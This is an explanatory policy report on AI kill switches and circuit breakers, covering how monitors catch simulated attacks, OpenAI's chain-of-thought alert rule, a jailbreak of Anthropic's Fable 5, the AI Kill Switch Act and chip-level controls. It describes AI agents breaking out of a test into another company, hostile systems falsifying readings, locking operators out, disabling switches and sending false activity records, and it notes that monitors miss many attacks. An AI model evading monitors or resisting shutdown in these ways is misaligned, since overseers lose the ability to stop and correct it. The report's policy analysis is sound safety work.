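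Even people watching a single machine can take hours to find a fault. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators faced some 2,000 alarms. They took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. Some instruments had failed, and the operators could not know which. As Scharre points out in the CNAS paper, everyone involved in running a nuclear plant wants it to be safe. A hostile AI system, however, could falsify some of the readings.

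Automated monitors do not solve the problem yet. Scribner (2026) reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that Anthropic's monitors tried ten times to spot each of 40 simulated attacks, in a test the company designed to be hard. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten tries, and only eight were caught every time. A breaker that relied on these monitors would not trigger during many deliberate attacks of this kind.

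OpenAI has since adopted a rule that lets staff act before they know the cause. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting, and are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An agent could keep working for up to an hour after detection. That would be far too slow for a trading agent that can breach its limits in 20 seconds, but the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted days.

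OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, the company had improved the monitor using lessons from that incident, so the result shows less about how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one. A model's chain of thought is also not always an accurate account of what it is doing.

Once a system is off, responders must decide how long to keep it off. If *p* is the chance that it would resume the harm, *L* the damage it would then do and *C* the cost of waiting for more evidence, waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose leaving a test run idle costs $10,000 and hostile agents could do $5 million of damage. Any chance above 0.2 per cent then justifies waiting. When a hospital or a power grid depends on the system, *C* may be high enough to justify a quick restart.

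The best reply to the objection about opponents is that it counts heavily against a timer that restarts everything after 15 minutes, but much less against an automatic stop, which limits the damage whether or not the system is hostile. A design can include the stop without the timer. For example, the sandbox that Tomašev and colleagues designed has an automatic halt but no automatic restart.

### Different incidents need different switches

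Even when responders know what kind of incident they face, they may not have a single place to stop it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the possible interventions into levels, from chips and buildings up to the software and network connections that let a model act. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation that can carry out the shutdown, which may not be the company that developed the model.

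An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. If a criminal is misusing a hosted model, the provider can cut off only that person's access. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, stopping it may require several owners to take broader measures at once.

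During an AI incident, someone would have to work out where it is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that measure, how officials can reach them, and how to tell whether it worked. Stock exchanges have settled nearly all of this beforehand, and they can stop trading without finding out who is selling.

Stopping an AI system worldwide is much harder than stopping it in one place. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but calls a worldwide one "an almost impossible thing to do". Even a local cut-off works only if the defenders know where the system is running. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen by September 2026, including the one at Hugging Face.

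*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures against a hostile AI system that has already spread around the world. The first is to shut down the global internet. The second is to damage electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion far above the ground could produce. The third is to release specialised AI programs against the hostile system. Gruetzemacher argues that even a partial network shutdown would disrupt a hostile system, but expects that copies would probably keep spreading. None of these options resembles a market halt, which costs little and ends on schedule.

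### The switch as a target

The other main objection, which would apply even if every incident were an accident, is that a shutdown requirement would build a weakness into systems that people increasingly depend on. Critics raised it against the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model.

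The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares an AI kill switch to a backdoor, a deliberate way around a system's normal protections. Banks, power grids and water systems are starting to use AI agents. If a developer can shut down its model everywhere, so can a criminal or hostile state that takes over the switch. An attacker could disrupt a hundred banks by breaking into the one company whose model they all use. Defenders would have to protect the switch all the time, because a single successful attack would be enough.

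The article's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data while guaranteeing the government a way to read them. The article presents the chip as a case of outsiders exploiting a backdoor, but its best-known flaw, a serious one that the cryptographer Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users block the government's access and keep the encryption. A kill switch could fail in the same way if the AI system it was supposed to stop learned to disable it. The article concedes that the Clipper Chip put the secrecy of messages at risk, whereas a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk.

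The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece by lawyers and technologists, also warns of new dangers to critical infrastructure. It favours rigorous testing and systems that are secure and resilient by design instead. CyberScoop's article likewise favours compulsory adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. These measures could prevent many incidents but would not stop one that had already begun, so a government could reasonably require both these measures and a kill switch.

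How much danger a legal requirement would add depends on where the model runs. The provider of a hosted model can already shut it off, and an attacker with full control of the provider's systems could probably do the same. An official's order to use this ability does not necessarily give attackers a new way in. The backdoor comparison is much stronger for a remote switch inside equipment that customers own, because the switch would give outsiders a power over that equipment that they did not have before.

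A government could misuse a shutdown switch that it legitimately controls. Foreign governments may hesitate to rely on American AI agents if the US government can have them turned off, and according to CyberScoop's article, European countries are already developing alternatives, partly because of this fear. A circuit breaker with a published threshold would offer some protection, since officials could not trigger it at will. Keeping the threshold secret, or letting officials decide each case, would make the switch harder for a hostile AI system to evade but easier for a government to abuse.

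Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that AI involves so many interconnected technologies that talk of a single kill switch is "reductive". A law that required one switch at each developer would leave out the cloud companies, network operators and customers whose systems an agent can also use. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks of a kill switch as a set of actions that can stop, isolate or safely limit a system. He thinks it depends on each company having decided beforehand what it will do when something goes wrong.

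### Making a switch harder to abuse

A physical cut-off, such as unplugging a power cable, avoids some of these dangers because a remote attacker cannot trigger it and a hostile AI system cannot block it by changing a password. The Washington Examiner piece opens with an imaginary AI that has locked its operators out of its own servers, which would defeat a software switch but not a physical one. Gruetzemacher proposes that large power plants and grids keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass through a computer network, and that restarting should require two authorised people on site.

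If a person has to walk to the switch, the system loses the main advantage of a circuit breaker, which is that it acts before people can. A sensor and a cut-off in the same building could act quickly without an outside connection, as refinery safety systems do when they detect dangerous conditions and stop a process. That would work for conditions that can be measured on site, such as unusual network traffic, but not for a harm visible only elsewhere, such as a break-in at another company.

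Another way to reduce the danger is to make most switches narrow. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a customer's entire account. According to Scribner, it works by blocking the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. Someone who stole the power to stop one agent could do little with it. The company could then protect the account-wide switch more heavily, for example by requiring two people to approve its use. Narrow switches also answer part of Baker's objection, because different owners can hold different ones. But responders can't use a narrow switch until they know which agent is at fault, and finding out may take longer than they have.

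The final defence is to make the breaker fail safely. Gruetzemacher argues that a damaged or hijacked breaker should leave the AI system disconnected, so that a hostile system gains nothing by disabling the breaker. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips in data centres could work the same way. Each chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

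Stopping by default also helps counter companies' reluctance to shut down their own systems. Vermeer says that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even when building one is easy, because a shutdown loses them business and puts them behind competitors. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff must pause a run unless they can show that the alarm is false, so they must pause if they are unsure. A company could still weaken such a rule by dismissing alarms too readily.

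But stopping by default makes sabotage easier. Someone could shut down every chip in Nitzberg's scheme by blocking the real messages for more than a minute, without having to forge one. An attacker could also force a stop by setting off more alarms than OpenAI's staff could check in half an hour. This risk may be acceptable for a training run, which can restart from a saved copy.

A market-style halt is less acceptable where "off" is not a safe state. When an earthquake struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the three active reactors shut down automatically, as designed. But the fuel still needed cooling, and the tsunami that followed disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators, so the pumps lost power and the reactors melted down. An AI system that ran pumps like these would need a breaker that switched them to a simpler controller and kept them running.

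## Whether anyone can order AI services to stop

The provider of a hosted model can cut off its users much as a stock exchange can halt trading. In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company's two newest models were offline everywhere.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including small AI systems called classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

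According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, ordering it to immediately cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. The order covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

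The government feared that attackers could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards with specially worded requests. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to do this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, using their method, they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

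David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that the government had known about them before Fable 5 came out.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide got it back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

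The episode shows that one provider's service can be stopped from a single point. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and access stopped there too. But the halt was much wider than the department had asked for, because the only method that worked in time to exclude foreigners also cut off every American, including defenders who relied on Mythos 5. A stock exchange avoids this problem because a trading halt applies to everyone.

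### Where else users could get the same help

When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture during the flash crash, sellers went to other venues. The June order likewise covered one company and left its competitors running.

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the code for the one exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own smaller models. The result for Kimi matters most, because Moonshot publishes its models' weights and nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy.

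Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Sacks described the danger as grave, but the government did not publish the evidence behind its order, so its side is harder to assess. Anthropic's tests also covered only the tasks in Amazon's report, and Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Users therefore probably had substitutes for the tasks in dispute, but not for the model's strongest abilities.

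A halt at one provider can thus hold back a dangerous new ability until a competitor matches it, which may not take long. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

Nobody has good figures on how many customers switched in June. Gordon reported on 16 June that Chinese models had taken the top four places by usage the previous week on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models. But the order arrived on the Friday evening of that week, so it can't explain most of the lead. Price is a more likely cause. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5.

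Later figures would be just as hard to interpret. Z.ai, also known as Knowledge Atlas, released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, within days of the suspension and used the suspension in its advertising. Some developers would have tried the model even without the suspension. The company's shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday after the order. Investors may have expected customers to switch, but the rise may also reflect their opinion of the new model.

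### An order without a published threshold

Anyone can look up how far the S&P 500 must fall to halt the stock market, but Anthropic had no similar rule to consult. Soon after the suspension, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis.

Legal commentators think the department probably used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately send a company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular export needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The department had sent these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

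It is unclear whether the law stretches that far. Rozenshtein considers what the controls might apply to:

- **The weights.** Export law fits these best, but Anthropic's weights never leave its servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous outputs.** The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled products, which arguably includes instructions for a cyberattack. If Anthropic's classifiers blocked such outputs, the government would have a weaker reason to ban all foreign use.
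- **Any use from abroad.** Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to foreign remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Anthropic complied and then settled the dispute through talks, so the order took effect without a test of its legal basis. How quickly it took effect therefore depended partly on the company's willingness to comply before disputing it.

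A secret order also raises suspicion about the government's motives. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but with a published threshold, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 and other models had crossed it.

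Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for jailbreaks. It would score each technique on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A government could require a halt when a technique reached a certain score. But people would have to judge each of these four factors, whereas an exchange can calculate a percentage fall in prices. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models or invest in them.

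### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress could replace such improvised orders with a fixed procedure. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize lawmakers for not making clear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The most detailed attempt to answer these questions is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July.

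The bill would cover AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offered such a system to others as a hosted service or something similar, and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt. Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down.

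The government could order a company to act once it had determined that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator had not intended, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

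*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower because it requires an incident to have already occurred, though most of the incidents it lists could happen before anyone was hurt. Only the incident defined by a count of deaths and damage resembles a stock market threshold. The others require someone to decide what an AI system intended or concealed, which could take days of investigation.

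The bill does not count incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out the gap this creates. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Officials could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that the agents were still in the test, and the dispute might last throughout the emergency.

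The bill would not clearly have authorised the June suspension either. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do something its makers tried to block, but it had not resisted a shutdown or caused $100 million of damage. The revenue test is another obstacle, because Fable 5 was three days old and had earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the bill means a particular model, every new model would be exempt until at least the following January. The government could close this gap in the detailed rules. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

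The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through CISA's director, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary might suspend a few accounts and leave the rest of the service running. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check this, by inspection if necessary.

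A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Stock exchanges do not need an appeals process for a 15-minute halt, because the halt ends before anyone could file an appeal.

| | Level 1 stock market halt | June 2026 suspension | AI Kill Switch Act |
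|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 7% fall in the S&P 500 | No published threshold | An incident on the bill's list |
| Who decides | Nobody on the day | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What stops | Trading in shares nationwide | Two models from one company | Part or all of one company's system |
| When it ends | After 15 minutes | When the government agrees | No fixed time |

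By this standard, the bill would create a kill switch that an official controls rather than a circuit breaker. But it also tells CISA to consider requiring graduated responses to a credible risk, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. CISA could set thresholds that trigger some of these responses automatically, as stock exchanges do with price bands.

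The reporting deadline is a more immediate weakness, because officials can't issue an emergency order before they learn of the incident. Companies would have 15 days to tell the government about an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI took 16 days to discover the break-in at Hugging Face, so under this deadline officials might not have heard about it until a month after the server outage.

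### When a company does not want to stop

Under every version of these powers, the company still operates the switch, and Vermeer warned that it may not want to lose business by using it. The June dispute fits that pattern. Sacks described the export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to act. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

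Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, after investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The offering gave it reasons both to keep its newest product on sale and to avoid a long fight with the government. It may also have believed that the jailbreak was minor. An outsider can't tell how much each of these influenced the company, so a company's own judgment is a poor trigger for a halt.

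Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Stock exchanges reduce the commercial problem by halting together. Each loses 15 minutes of trading, but none loses it to a rival that stayed open. If only one AI company is ordered to stop, it could lose customers to competitors that keep running. A rule that stopped every model with the same dangerous ability would be fairer and more effective, but it would also interrupt far more useful work.

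The AI Kill Switch Act relies on fines instead. A company that defied a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. For a company that only just met the bill's $500 million revenue test, each day of defiance could cost about two weeks' revenue. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would take in more each day than the maximum fine, so the fine alone would not make defiance unprofitable. The company might still obey to protect its reputation, and the government could also ask a court to intervene. The government could impose the fine only after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing.

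*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if private companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. A court could compel an unwilling data centre operator, but that would take time. The paper puts cutting the electricity last among the possible steps because it is the least precise and most expensive, and neither federal nor state officials could lawfully order it fast enough.

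Their main example shows how an order could reach the wrong company. A developer licenses the weights of its best model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model for commercial cybersecurity work and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending the firm false activity records. The developer can't turn this copy off. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would probably meet the revenue test for its own service, but the firm running the agent might not. The government could then order the developer to stop an agent it doesn't run, but have no power under the bill over the firm that does.

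### California's plan and the other bills

California, home to several of the largest AI companies, could act before Congress does. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving the kill switch from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

Two months later, the state published recommendations drawn up with a panel of four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use this power when a company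 refused to contain its own system.

California would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. In the Hugging Face case, that would have brought the report up to 13 days sooner, but it would not have helped OpenAI discover the break-in sooner. Independent auditors, who would test models throughout development and use, might find some problems earlier. The panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Companies now choose their own, and a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the state senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with them.

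Congress might override parts of this plan. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for the most advanced AI. As introduced, it would stop states from adding substantive obligations in those areas. That could override California's audits and 48-hour deadline, but the effect on a state shutdown order is less clear. In November, Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

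Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous abilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean as proposals for AI kill switches.

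The table is current as of the start of December 2026. None of the bills had become law by then, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed 12 June, lifted 30 June |
| Federal framework for reviewing models before release, under a June executive order | Completed by 1 August, according to a White House official, but still unpublished on 6 August |
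| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced; outline of a revision published 19 November |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced |
| S. 5417 and Kean's bill | Introduced |
| California's executive order | In effect since September |
| California's shutdown power | Recommended 18 November; needs legislation |

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the term ends. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November, and his party will control the House from January, so the idea will probably return if the bill fails. In California, legislators can propose new bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly with them on a shutdown law. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI, has urged Governor Newsom to act sooner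 by calling a special session or using his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### What a national order cannot reach

A government's power over a hosted model depends more on who runs the model than on where its users live. The June order came from Washington and cut off users worldwide. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme for defenders, but their governments had no say in the order.

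In September the British government rejected calls for a national kill switch, partly because a switch would not affect powerful systems built in the United States, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). Britain could presumably order local data centres and network operators to cut a system off. That might protect some British users, but the system would keep running elsewhere and could still affect Britain.

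The United States is in the same position towards providers based in other countries. The AI Kill Switch Act is not limited to American companies, and it would let CISA investigate abroad where other applicable laws allow. But a Chinese company with no American offices or customers could probably ignore an American order and any fines attached to it. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese rules require AI providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before release if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Chinese officials therefore know whom to contact in an emergency, and American officials would have to ask them for help.

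The US government could try to block a foreign AI service from reaching the United States, but internet traffic enters the country by many routes. Colgan and colleagues point out that blocking them all would involve many private network companies, and that missing one could defeat the effort. They also consider the legal powers for ordering such a block ill-suited, untested or both. Even a complete block would leave the service running for users in other countries.

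Using a national power to stop AI services may also weaken it. After the June suspension, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected governments and companies abroad to look at non-American models until Washington explained how it would judge American ones. South Korea already had a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. If more countries move to their own providers, a future American order will stop fewer of the systems that people use. Stock exchange halts give foreign investors less reason to leave because they are short, follow known rules and treat foreign and domestic investors alike.

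## Whether computing hardware can serve as the point of control

An order to stop a model works only if the company obeys it. Every model needs chips and electricity to run, so officials could stop one without its developer's help by shutting down the hardware. Chips and data centres could serve as the point of control, as exchanges do for trading, only if most AI work ran at sites that officials know about and can close.

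### Few makers and a few large owners

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms supply the fast memory that the chips need. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory, or even halt production, but a halt would not affect chips already in use.

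A few companies also own most of the existing chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

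OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. If either developer refused to stop a model, the companies that own the hardware could stop it.

Large sites are also hard to hide. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

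Officials would still lack the complete list of venues that a stock market regulator has. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to named companies. Of the rest, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. A catalogue of the largest data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers sites holding only 15 per cent of the total, though a wider search would find more.

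### Cutting off a site or a customer

The bluntest way to stop AI hardware is to switch off a data centre's power. The operator can cut the power to every chip from one place, within seconds and without modifying the chips. Cutting the grid supply may not be enough, because large data centres have backup batteries and generators that someone would also have to disconnect.

Disconnecting the site from outside networks is less drastic. It keeps the models inside from acting or copying themselves elsewhere, and investigators can examine the machines while they are still running.

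Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers, so closing or disconnecting a shared site to stop one of them could interrupt many unrelated businesses. The site's operator, a government, or an attacker who broke into the site's power controls could also close it to harm a particular customer.

A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, can act more selectively by ending the programs running under one customer's account and cancelling the access keys that could start new ones. Providers can do this today, usually within minutes, without disrupting other customers in the building. This is the hardware control most similar to an exchange suspending trading in one share.

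A cloud provider can spot a large training run without reading the customer's data. Its billing records already show how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a customer spreads a training run over several providers.

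A customer cut off by one provider can try another, much as sellers of Accenture shares turned to other exchanges during the flash crash. Providers may also have a financial stake in the decision. Google rents chips to Anthropic and sells competing models, so it could gain from cutting Anthropic off, but any provider loses rent when it stops a large customer's jobs. A rule would need to settle in advance who can order a cut-off and how the customer can challenge it.

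### Checking where chips are

Officials can't close a site they don't know about, which is one reason some people propose making chips report their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main method. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the secret key that identifies it.

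Nvidia has built optional software that verifies a chip's location, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. But its trade association told Congress in March 2026 that compulsory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports compulsory tracking, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

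The Chip Security Act is a bill meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. It covers chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them, so it would not help officials find chips that stay in the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and "periodic" inspections could satisfy it instead of electronic checks. Rehman points out that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

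On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress passes one every year, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

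A location check would not stop a chip. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill of that name, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation. A failed check gives investigators a lead, but finding the chip could take weeks. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that timed messages backed by inspections would help enforce export controls at an affordable cost, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

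The checks do not interrupt anyone's work, but an attacker who broke into the system could learn where governments and armies keep their chips. CSET recommends that an independent organisation run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Chips that need permission to run

Manufacturers could also build chips that need a valid licence to work. Each chip would contain a code for checking digital signatures. A regulator would issue signed licences, each good for a certain period or number of calculations, and the chip would check the signature and count down. If the regulator did not renew the licence, the chip would slow down or stop. Scribner reports that CNAS proposed such chips in 2024 and suggested that countries coordinate so that all the most advanced chips would work this way.

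*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the chip can check a licence offline and someone can deliver a renewal by hand, so it does not need a constant connection. But the length of the licence determines how quickly a halt takes effect. If licences last 30 days and chips renew on different dates, half the chips will have stopped 15 days after a regulator stops issuing licences, and all of them after 30 days. Chips that need a signal every minute, as Nitzberg suggested, would stop almost at once.

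No regulator can use such a system today. Ansari describes a design that would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across each chip, so that nobody could defeat it by disabling one. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Building licence checks into hardware could take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use could take another four. Even if work began now, the system would not be ready until the early 2030s.

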